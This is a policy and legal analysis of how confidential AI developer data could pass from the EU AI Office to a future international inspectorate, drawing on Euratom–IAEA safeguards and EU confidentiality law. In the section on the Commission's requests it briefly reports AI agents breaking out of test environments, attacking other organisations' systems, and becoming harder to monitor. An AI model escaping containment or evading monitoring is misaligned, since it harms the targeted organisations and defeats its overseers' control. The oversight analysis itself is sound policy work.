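# Confidentiality and the transfer of firm data from regional regulators to a global inspectorate

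## The route from firm to inspectorate and the two ways it fails

An international inspectorate checks whether states keep an agreement they have made with one another. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Much of what inspectors have to see belongs to companies, and some of it is a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A maker of nuclear fuel does not want its rivals to learn how its plant works, but the IAEA has to know something about this to account for the uranium in the plant.

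An agreement between states on artificial intelligence would raise the same difficulty, probably in a sharper form. If states promised one another not to train models above a certain size, or to test the most capable ones before release, an inspectorate would want both compute data and model data. Compute data cover the number, type and location of the chips, how long they were used, and the total number of operations. Model data include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), source code, training method, evaluation results and safety documents. Developers guard most of this closely, partly because a copy of the weights is, for most purposes, a copy of the product.

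### Firm, regulator, inspectorate

The data start with the firm. In Europe they may then pass to a regional regulator, a body with legal powers over firms in several states. If an inspectorate exists, some of the data then go on to it, a step usually called onward transfer.

An inspectorate has two reasons to get firm data from regional regulators instead of going straight to the firm. First, it gets its authority from states, and it cannot fine a company or demand its files unless they give it the power to do so. A regional regulator already has such powers. Second, firms object, with some justification, to answering the same questions twice.

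Europe's nuclear industry faced both problems half a century ago. Six western European states founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957. European Commission officials now carry out its safeguards, the accounting and inspections that verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Plant operators must describe their facilities to Euratom, keep operating records and admit its inspectors, and Euratom can impose sanctions on them. The IAEA was founded the same year but works worldwide. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, so an operator in Belgium or Italy could have had two sets of inspectors counting the same fuel. Seven states and Euratom settled the matter in an agreement with the IAEA, set out in the IAEA's *Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany* (1973).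 Article 4 commits all the parties to avoid unnecessary duplication. Euratom gathers the operators' data and reports to the IAEA, which checks Euratom's findings.

The EU AI Office is the nearest equivalent to Euratom for AI. It is part of the European Commission and supervises firms that offer what the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as large language models. The act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI across the Union, including duties for these firms. The AI Office can ask them for documents, and the Commission can fine a firm that withholds them. The duties apply to any developer that puts such a model on the European market, so the AI Office may well receive the secrets of American or Chinese firms. *Recital 167*, in the act's preamble, calls on everyone who applies the act to protect trade secrets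 and confidential business information. The binding duty is in Article 78.

Outside Europe this middle layer is thin. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an essay on the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026, Lee and Hedlin point out that the leading developers in both countries do not currently supply the information such a channel would need. No federal law in the United States specifically requires AI firms to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills that would do so have stalled in Congress, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 contains no duty to report to a regulator. An inspectorate seeking American data would therefore find no federal body with a legal right to hold it. China's government has wide authority over its technology companies but has spread their supervision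 over several agencies.

### No inspectorate for AI exists yet

For AI, the step from regulator to inspectorate is hypothetical. In December 2026 no international body had the right to inspect AI developers or data centres, and no group of states had publicly opened negotiations to create one.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed an authority on the model of the IAEA that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a newsletter from the UN Foundation, argues that nuclear-style verification is "nearly impossible" for AI because the IAEA polices scarce materials and state-run plants, while anyone can copy software and carry it across a border. It prefers the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel and leaves enforcement to national regulators. A body of that kind would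 need much less firm data, since the regulators would keep most of it at home, but it would have to take far more on trust. The objection about copying is much stronger for finished models than for the computing that trains them, because chips and data centres are physical objects that an inspector can count.

The proposal now before governments is milder. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados by calling on member states to start talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, he wants the framework in place by 2027 and backed by independent oversight. It would include independent tests of advanced models and reports of serious incidents across borders. But Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*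 describes the outcome as a political appeal, not an agreement, and notes that there is no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Before the summit Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technology, said the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation but a structure within which countries can build their own safety institutions, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. "Independent oversight" could one day mean inspectors with a right of entry, but Gill's description suggests otherwise.

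A declaration led by Finland and Norway comes closer to the question of an institution. According to the [Re]Group Playbook's summary, it urges states to work through the UN and to explore whether the world needs a new AI body. Head Topics reports that 32 states and the European Commission have signed it. This falls far short of a mandate to negotiate, but the Commission's signature is of some interest because the AI Office is part of the Commission.

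The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are discussing AI, but not the transfer of firm data to an inspectorate. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected their new dialogue to cover good practice in testing models before release and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Under these measures, neither side checks what the other tells it. Trump does not want anyone else to check either. On the day of the meeting, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that his country opposes "any form of globalist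 regulation" of AI, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

More meetings are on the calendar: an informal session of the UN General Assembly on 15 December 2026, then a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Who would have power to enforce anything is still unsettled, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

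### Leak and veto

Onward transfer can go wrong in two ways. The data can reach people who should not have them or fail to reach the inspectorate.

A leak is any disclosure of firm data to someone not entitled to them, whether by theft, carelessness or intent. In the nuclear case, the IAEA receives a description of each plant's general layout and how material flows through it. An inspector who gave that description to a competing manufacturer would be leaking it. To prevent this, Article 6 of the IAEA agreement requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and allows it to give specific information only to its own Board and to the staff who need it for their safeguards work.

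The damage could be harder to contain with AI. A regulator might hold a copy of a model's weights to run its own tests, and an intruder might copy the file. Biometric Update observes that nobody can recall weights once they have left the developer's control. The thief would need only enough computers to run the model, whereas a competitor who steals the layout of a fuel plant still has to build the plant.

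A veto is any power by which a firm, a state or the regional regulator can stop a transfer, or delay it until it is useless. Article 9 of the IAEA agreement contains a mild one. The agency must obtain the consent of Euratom and the states before it assigns an inspector to them. Euratom may object to an inspector at any time, even after the appointment, and the agency must then propose someone else. The article does not require Euratom to give a reason. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the agency's Director General can take the matter to its Board of Governors, which decides what to do. The article sets no deadline for resolving the dispute.

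There is an AI example from June 2026, although it concerned customers rather than inspectors. The US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after a report that someone had found a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. An international inspectorate employs foreign nationals almost by definition. If one had been testing either model that month, its work would have stopped too, regardless of the terms of its founding agreement.

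The obvious remedy for each failure makes the other more likely. To make sure that the inspectorate gets what it needs, states can require the firm to send everything to the regulator and the regulator to send everything on, but this creates three copies instead of one and gives three sets of staff access. To prevent leaks, states can require the consent of the firm, its home government and the regulator before any data is sent, but then any of the three can block the transfer.

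Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of a copy has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The risk of a leak is then 2 per cent with one holder and 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent, with three. If three parties must each consent to a request, and each independently refuses one in ten, then 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of requests get through. Both calculations understate the problem. Thieves target the weakest holder, so one careless office can expose the data however careful the other two are. A state with something to hide is the most likely to refuse, so the 27 per cent of requests that are blocked would probably include a large share of the cases the inspectorate exists to find.

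Each failure also makes the other more likely. A company whose secrets leaked through an inspectorate would have good reason to ask its government to refuse the next request. An inspectorate that expects refusals has reason to collect more data than it needs while it has access, and to keep the excess.

One way to ease both problems is to send less data. Article 8 of the IAEA agreement allows the agency to require only the minimum information it needs for its task. The total compute used in a training run is worth less to a thief than the training code, and a firm has less reason to resist sharing it. The minimum the inspectorate needs to do its job is hard to determine and will differ between compute data and model data.

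### Independence

Even with no leaks, no vetoes, and a modest, well-protected report arriving from the regulator every month, the inspectorate could still fail. If it sees only what the regulator chooses to send, its verdict is effectively the regulator's. It can check that the figures in a report agree with one another, but it has no way to notice a training run that the report leaves out.

Independence is the inspectorate's ability to reach its own findings, including that the regulator is wrong. It matters because the regulator is not neutral. Euratom belongs to the states whose conduct the IAEA verifies, and the AI Office would be in the same position if the EU's members joined an agreement on AI. The Chinese or US government would want better evidence of European compliance than the word of a European office.

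Outsiders may be even more suspicious. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. In an interview with Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, she recalls developing countries asking whether talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology, as some feel the nuclear treaty did. An inspectorate that passed on the findings of rich countries' regulators would do little to reassure them.

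Under Article 3 of the IAEA agreement, the agency must verify the findings of Euratom's system, and its verification must include its own measurements and observations. It must also take due account of how effective Euratom's system is, so it need not repeat all the work. Under Article 19, if the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, it may report the matter, and under the agency's statute such reports go as far as the UN Security Council. Euratom and its members therefore gain little from withholding information, because missing evidence can itself be grounds for a report.

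Independence has a price in the terms already set out. Every measurement that the inspectorate makes for itself puts firm data in one more pair of hands, and gives the firm and its government one more thing to refuse. Any scheme for passing AI developers' data to an international body will have to settle five questions:

- What is the smallest set of facts that would answer the inspectorate's question, and does anyone need the underlying data to establish them?
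- Who ends up holding a copy, under what duty of secrecy, and what happens to a person who breaks it?
- Does the law under which the regulator obtained the data allow it to pass them on?
- Who can say no, for how long, and who decides when the refusal has gone on too long?
- If the regulator made a mistake, or lied, how would the inspectorate find out?

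## What the EU AI Office can collect from AI developers

An inspectorate that depends on a regional regulator can receive only what the regulator holds or can obtain. The AI Act sets those limits for the EU AI Office, whose powers to enforce the act against developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The office can do anything from asking for a document to demanding to work inside a developer's own systems. Under Article 3, in the copy of the law in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, references to the office mean the Commission, so the two names are interchangeable below.

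### Documents that developers must keep ready

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires each provider (the firm that develops a model and markets it under its own name) to write technical documentation and keep it up to date, covering how the firm trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The firm hands over this documentation when the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. The office may therefore hold no documentation for a model that has been on sale for months, and an inspectorate that wanted some might have to wait while the office asked the firm for it.

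Annex XI of the act sets the minimum contents of a model's technical documentation. For every model, these include the architecture, number of parameters, training method, nature and source of the training data, computing used, training time, and known or estimated energy consumption. For the most capable models, the annex also requires the evaluation criteria, a description of any adversarial testing (attempts by testers to make the model misbehave) and an account of how the software components fit together, according to an extract published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The annex does not mention weights, source code or the location of the chips. An inspectorate would learn how much computing the firm claims to have used, but would have little to check that claim against.

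There are two large exceptions. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the model's weights and architecture, does not have to produce the documentation unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk. According to EUbusiness, developers also have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The act uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable models. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which is ten trillion trillion additions or multiplications. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidance says that this duty applies when providers "know they are developing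 one of the most advanced models", so notice can arrive while training is still under way. According to the Commission's questions and answers on the act, developers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

This notification is the closest thing in EU law to the declarations on which nuclear safeguards rest. If states agreed to limit the size of training runs, an inspectorate would want this information first. But the developer supplies the figure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell object more broadly that the act's most demanding duties rest on what firms declare about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results, which would be worth doing even without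 an inspectorate.

Most of the relevant developers have also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code they can use to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, they send the AI Office a report on the risks of each model in the group. They may black out parts only where their home country's national security laws require it, which gives that country's government some say over what the AI Office reads.

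### Requests for information

In addition to the documents, the Commission may ask a model's provider for any information necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the act, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the office, can also prompt a request.

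Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's powers over model developers as an escalating sequence that starts with the power to request information. The office prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. If a firm ignores a formal request, the Commission can issue another and then fine the firm, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Fines can reach 3 per cent of annual turnover.

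The words "necessary" and "complies with the act" would limit what an inspectorate could learn through the AI Office. If it asked how many chips a developer owns, the office could put the question to the developer only if the answer bore on a duty in the AI Act, and the act does not limit how many chips a developer may own. The office also could not use Article 91 to ask the cloud company that rents out the chips, unless that company also provides models, as Google and Microsoft do.

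### Access to the model itself

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model directly instead of relying on documents about it. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The copy of the article hosted by Better Regulation gives two grounds for an evaluation: the office lacks the information it needs to judge compliance after using Article 91, or it is investigating systemic risks across the Union, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. A request from an international body is not a ground, so the inspectorate would have to persuade the office that its concern was also a European one.

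Until July 2026 it was unclear how far such access could go. The act mentions APIs (the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another), other technical means and source code. Article 2 of European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission can demand:

- the weights and the source code;
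- internal access to the model, beyond what a customer gets;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with it.

The access may include every level that the developer grants its own employees, and may go further. The decision must set a time limit and can specify technical minimums, such as the model's response speed. The developer must not impose constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, such as an interface so slow that testers cannot finish their work.

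The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what its officials do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A developer that watched the tests could learn the questions and train the next version to answer them. But logs are also the usual way to find out who copied a file. With the developer's logging off, the Commission's own records would be the main evidence of what its staff had opened, so a developer that suspected them of a leak would have to ask the Commission for proof.

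Officials could examine weights on the developer's machines without taking a copy, and could then pass on only their results. The regulation leaves the form of access to each decision. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and might want to bring a model into them. It can also appoint outside experts, who would see the same material under a duty of confidentiality. The developer cannot refuse outside experts but may object to an individual's independence or qualifications. Article 14 of the regulation also allows the Commission to set the method and duration of real-time information sharing, through APIs or similar means. A live feed would give an inspectorate more information than a yearly report but would be harder to protect.

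The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that "blocking a model evaluation is finable on its own". The Commission does not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

### Entering the premises

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 75a to the AI Act in July 2026. The article lets the AI Office inspect firms remotely or on site. Officials may enter a firm's premises, which none of the powers above allows, and may examine data on any medium, take copies, question staff and seal rooms or records. They can also order a firm to retain data. If the firm resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not question the need for the inspection. A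 firm that continues to resist faces penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

The power covers only AI systems, meaning finished products, that Article 75(1) assigns to the office. These are products that run on a model from the same company or group, and products that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A developer's chat assistant that runs on the developer's own model falls in the first category, which has exceptions, including certain systems for critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts. The article gives no separate right to inspect a model, but an inspector looking into the chat assistant could still come across files about the underlying model and copy them if they were relevant.

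The other limit is geographical. Officials may enter only premises "located in the Union of the operator concerned". If an American developer had an office in Dublin and a training cluster in Texas, the AI Office could enter the Dublin office but not the cluster. It also could not use the wider powers of ordinary market surveillance to enter the cluster, because the regulation's preamble forbids the AI Office to use a general power to escape the limits of a specific one.

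Suppose an inspector in Dublin uses a computer connected to the servers in Texas. The regulation covers data "irrespective of the medium", which plainly includes electronic files, but it is unclear whether this extends to files on a foreign server. A developer would probably contest the point in court. Access to data centres inside the Union is also uncertain, because developers often train in data centres owned by others, and a rented rack may not be part of the premises "of the operator concerned".

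Article 92 is therefore the stronger instrument for a model hosted abroad. It applies wherever the servers are because the developer must provide electronic access itself, so officials in Brussels could test the model while its weights stayed in Texas. If the developer refused, the Commission could fine it and keep the model off the European market. This is a serious threat to a company with many European customers, but no threat to a company with none or to a government laboratory. Article 2 of the implementing regulation refers to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The model may have been trained on a different cluster, which may now be used for other work.

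### What the Commission has asked for

Before August 2026, the office relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. In May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while Anthropic had not granted access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June, after months of EU requests.

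The first formal requests went out in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had been asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. She did not name the developers. A second set of requests concerned copyright and training data. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) puts the number of companies at more than 30, across the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the copyright requests went to firms that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks.

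Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that all the replies on safety had arrived by November and that the office was analysing them. Some of those replies may now be among the most sensitive documents in Brussels, because a full account of how a developer protects its model weights would show a thief which defences to defeat.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there were, which occurred in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk also mentions a question about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

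ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation for the Commission's new questions. The firms had been filing incident reports, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A power to demand documents does not help when the firm itself has not noticed an incident, so an inspectorate that relied on the AI Office for information would miss the same incidents.

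None of the questions Virkkunen has described concerns chips or training compute. She said the Commission always begins with requests for information and could open investigations later. The office is still small. According to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe, around 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the new powers began, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that another 38 people would join to monitor companies.

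### Training runs and tests outside the act

The AI Office's right to ask about the summer's incidents is disputed. Article 2 of the act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and these incidents happened during tests. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that specialists therefore consider the act inapplicable. However, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's view that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

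The Commission's case looks weak if it relies on the act's exception for "testing in real world conditions". The act defines this as planned testing of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned these break-outs. The Commission has a stronger case when it asks how companies assess and contain risk in general, because both companies already sell powerful models in Europe and must answer its questions about them.

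For an inspectorate, the exclusion is probably the most serious gap in the list. An agreement to limit training would apply to work inside laboratories before release, and perhaps matter most for models that nobody intends to sell. The duty to notify at 10^25 operations applies during training, but only to firms that intend to put the model on the European market. The act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

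The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive provides a little more information by requiring operators of larger data centres to report their energy use. These reports could help an inspectorate find large sites or identify one whose consumption does not match its owner's account. However, a building's annual total does not show what its chips were used for, since a site that serves chatbot customers can use as much power as one that trains a new model.

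The table lists the data roughly in order of how much damage a leak would do, from least to most. The last two columns are judgments, and a particular agreement could change the last one considerably.

| Data | Who holds them | Harm if they leak | Use to a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use of a data centre | Its operator, and the authorities that collect the reports | Small | Weak evidence, but it can point to sites worth a closer look |
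| Notice that a model has passed 10^25 operations | The developer and the AI Office | Small after release; before it, rivals learn of a coming product | Shows that a large training run exists |
| Total operations and training time | The developer; the AI Office on request | Modest: rivals can estimate costs | Answers the main question if the agreement limits the size of training runs, provided the figure is true |
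| Number, type and location of chips, with run times | The developer and any cloud company; the AI Office only if the data bear on the AI Act | Moderate: shows a firm's capacity, and tells a saboteur where to go | High: allows a check on the declared total |
| Incident reports | The developer and the AI Office | Moderate to high: may describe weaknesses that others can exploit | High for duties to report or contain failures |
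| Evaluation results and safety documents | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office | Moderate to high: show where a model's safeguards fail | High if the agreement requires tests before release |
| Training method and details of the training data | The developer; the AI Office on request | High: rivals can copy years of work | Low for limits on compute; moderate for judging what a model can do |
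| Source code | The developer; the AI Office if it demands access | High | Moderate: helps to confirm how a training run counted its operations |
| Weights | The developer, and any cloud company that hosts the model; the AI Office if it demands access and takes a copy | Very high, and permanent | Needed to repeat tests on the real model; of little use for counting chips |

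## The secrecy duties of the AI Office

By November 2026 the AI Office had developers' answers to its safety questions, including ones about how they stop people from stealing their models. The main rule on what its staff may do with such answers is Article 78 of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council left it as it was in July 2026, when they amended Articles 77 and 95 but none in between.

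### Article 78

Article 78(1) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, the national authorities that supervise the market, the notified bodies (organisations that certify products) and any other person "involved in the application of this Regulation". A contractor who helps the AI Office test models therefore owes the same duty as the Office's director. An inspector from an international body probably would not, because the inspector would be applying a treaty and not the AI Act. The inspectorate would need its own secrecy duty, and Article 78(5) requires a guarantee of that kind before secrets can be shared with regulators outside the Union.

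The AI Office's duty of secrecy covers intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. It also covers the effective enforcement of the act, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. Only the first group belongs to the firm, so even if a developer agreed to let an inspectorate see its whole file, the AI Office could still withhold the questions it uses to test models, since a leak would spoil later tests.

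Under the second paragraph, authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk of AI systems and for using their powers under the law. This wording is awkward for the AI Office, which supervises models as well as finished systems. A developer might argue that every request must meet both conditions, but a court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the office little of its power to question model developers under Article 91. Under either reading, the office may not collect data in case an inspectorate later wants them.

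The same paragraph requires "adequate and effective" cybersecurity, but it sets no technical standard and does not require the office to tell a firm about a break-in. The authorities must also delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

Paragraph 4 preserves the existing rights and duties of the Commission, the member states and the notified bodies to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders, as well as duties to give information under national criminal law. It does not mention an inspectorate and creates no new right to share information. The Commission could perhaps use it to defend a public warning about a dangerous model, but could hardly use it to justify sending training records to an inspectorate every month.

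### Professional secrecy and business secrets

The Commission's staff owe a second duty under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). They must not disclose information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about firms, their business relations and their costs, even after they leave their posts. Because this duty is in a treaty, the Parliament and the Council cannot remove it by amending the AI Act.

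An official who breaks the duty faces disciplinary action, and the Union may have to pay damages. In the best-known case, Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission internal documents in 1973 about the company's treatment of competitors. Commission officials later handed copies to Roche's subsidiaries. Roche worked out that Adams was the source, and the Swiss police arrested him. In 1985, more than ten years after the arrest, the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay for half of the harm he had suffered and held him responsible for the rest. A developer whose weights had leaked would presumably also wait years for compensation, and no court could get the stolen copies back.

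Article 339 does not define professional secrecy, so the courts have had to. The leading case is the Court of First Instance's *Bank Austria Creditanstalt AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2006). Bank Austria had belonged to a cartel of Austrian banks and tried to stop the Commission from publishing parts of its decision on the cartel. The court, now called the General Court, held that professional secrecy covers information if:

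- only a limited number of people know it;
- its disclosure could seriously harm the person who supplied it, or somebody else;
- the interest that disclosure would harm objectively deserves protection.

A court decides the last point by weighing the firm's interest against the public interest in open government. Bank Austria lost, and a firm that the Commission has fined cannot expect protection merely because the details of its offence are embarrassing.

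Model weights would easily pass this test. The location of a large data centre would often fail it, because planning authorities, neighbours and anyone with satellite images already know where it is. The total computing used in a training run is harder to classify. Some developers publish the figure, and outsiders can estimate it for others, but before a model is released, rivals may be able to infer from it what is coming.

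Suspicions about a firm can also be secret. In the Court of First Instance's *Pergan Hilfsstoffe für industrielle Prozesse GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (2007), a German chemicals firm objected to passages in a published cartel decision that described it as a participant. The Commission had not fined Pergan because the time limit had passed, so there was no finding against Pergan it could challenge in court. The court held that professional secrecy covered the passages. The AI Office's unproven doubts about a developer would be very useful to an inspectorate, but they are among the information the office is least free to share.

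Business secrets are a narrower class with stronger protection. In *Postbank NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1996), the Court of First Instance defined them as information that can seriously harm its owner if it is merely passed to another person, even without publication. An inspectorate's promise to keep a training method secret would therefore not remove the risk, because under this definition the transfer itself can cause the harm.

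Article 78 protects trade secrets except in the cases listed in Article 5 of the 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, which lets companies sue people who unlawfully obtain, use or disclose their secrets. Article 5 protects four groups of defendants: people exercising freedom of expression, whistleblowers who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, workers who inform their representatives, and people protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

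The last exception is a weak basis for regular transfers to an inspectorate. If the Union joined an agreement on AI, the agreement would bind its institutions, and a lawyer could argue that checking compliance had become a legitimate interest under EU law. But the exception gives a defence to somebody who has already disclosed a secret. It does not oblige an official to disclose one, and it does not cancel Article 339 or the other interests that Article 78 protects.

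### Requests from the public

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to see the Commission's documents, so a journalist or a rival firm can ask for a developer's file. The Commission must refuse if releasing the file would harm commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. The General Court considered both exceptions in *Schenker v Commission* (2014), which concerned a cartel.

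Refusing access to documents can take a lot of work. An Austrian consumer association that was suing a bank in a cartel asked for the Commission's file on the cartel. The Commission refused the whole request because examining so many documents would be too great a burden. In *Verein für Konsumenteninformation v Commission of the European Communities* (2005), the Court of First Instance held that the Commission must in principle examine each document individually. The Court of Justice has since relaxed this rule for some investigations, including those into cartels, by letting the Commission presume that releasing the file would do harm. It is not yet clear whether the same presumption covers files under the AI Act. If it does not, a few large requests could occupy much of a small office's staff.

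Correspondence with an inspectorate would be easier to protect, because the regulation also exempts documents whose release would harm international relations, and no public interest can override that exemption.

### Outside experts

An expert whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model has nearly the same secrecy duties as Commission staff. Article 3 of the implementing regulation adopted by the Commission in July 2026 requires the Commission to check the expert's information security before the appointment, and the expert to maintain it throughout. The expert is also bound by Article 339 and by Article 78(2), which includes a duty to delete data. The Commission can end the appointment if the expert does not protect secrets adequately.

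The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets separate rules for the scientific panel, which can have up to 60 members. Up to a fifth of them may come from outside the European Economic Area. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Members sign a declaration of confidentiality and can lose their seats if they break it. Neither regulation provides for fining an expert who leaks information, so any heavier penalty would have to come from another source, such as national criminal law.

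Panel members do not automatically have access to firm data. The rapporteur, the member who leads a task, needs the support of a third of the panel (20 people, if it is full) to ask for a developer's documents. The rapporteur must show that the task cannot be done without them and that the request is no broader or more detailed than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees and the developer supplies the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task may read them, for a limited time and through a secure channel. The rapporteur must first declare that the documents will be used only for the stated purpose. The office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

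The AI Office's arrangement for sharing developers' data with its advisory panel is the closest existing model for passing such data to an independent body. It would be a sound way to limit leaks from an inspectorate. However, the office controls every step, which is tolerable for a panel that advises it but not for inspectors who may have to report that the office is wrong.

### Files in proceedings for fines

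Article 9(1) of the 2026 regulation also bars the Commission from disclosing documents or making them accessible if they contain business secrets or other confidential information, subject to exceptions in the act and in the rules on access to the file. The ban covers only information that the Commission obtains for proceedings it has formally opened with a view to a fine. It does not cover the answers to ordinary requests that the Commission had received by November 2026, when Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step. The confidentiality of those answers depends on Article 78 and Article 339.

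Once such proceedings begin, the firm under investigation has a right to see the evidence, which may include its rivals' secrets. The Commission can show the unredacted documents to outside lawyers and technical experts whom the firm has engaged and named in advance. These advisers may not pass the contents to the firm, and may use them only in those proceedings or in related cases under the AI Act. The Commission can also require a document's owner to justify each claim of secrecy. The owner can contest disclosure if it answers, but may lose the protection if it fails to justify its claims.

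### Use for another purpose

The AI Office obtains data to enforce the AI Act. An inspectorate would want to use the data to check whether states were complying with a treaty, and nothing in Article 78 authorises that use.

The rule is strictest for the finished products that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. Under the new Article 75a(8), the office may use information it collects about them "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The preamble to the July 2026 amendments likewise lets the Commission use information obtained under the AI Act for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, only if the firm agrees, and vice versa. If the Commission needs a firm's consent to use its data under another law it also enforces, it can hardly send the data to a foreign inspectorate without a clear legal basis.

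No such explicit sentence exists for models. The limit comes from the duty to name a purpose in each request, from Article 78(2) and from older competition cases. In 1992 the Court of Justice held that Spain's competition authority could not use as evidence information that banks had given to the Commission, but could take it into account in deciding whether to open a case of its own. In *Postbank* the court went a little further and held that professional secrecy did not oblige the Commission to stop companies from producing its confidential documents in national courts.

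Both rulings concern authorities and courts inside the Union, which EU law requires to protect the secrets, so they do not establish that the secrets may be passed to a global inspectorate. The Spanish compromise might still suit an inspectorate, which could treat a tip from the AI Office as a reason to ask its own questions and base its verdict only on what it then found. This would also help its independence. However, the inspectorate would need the power to ask those questions, and the tip itself might be confidential.

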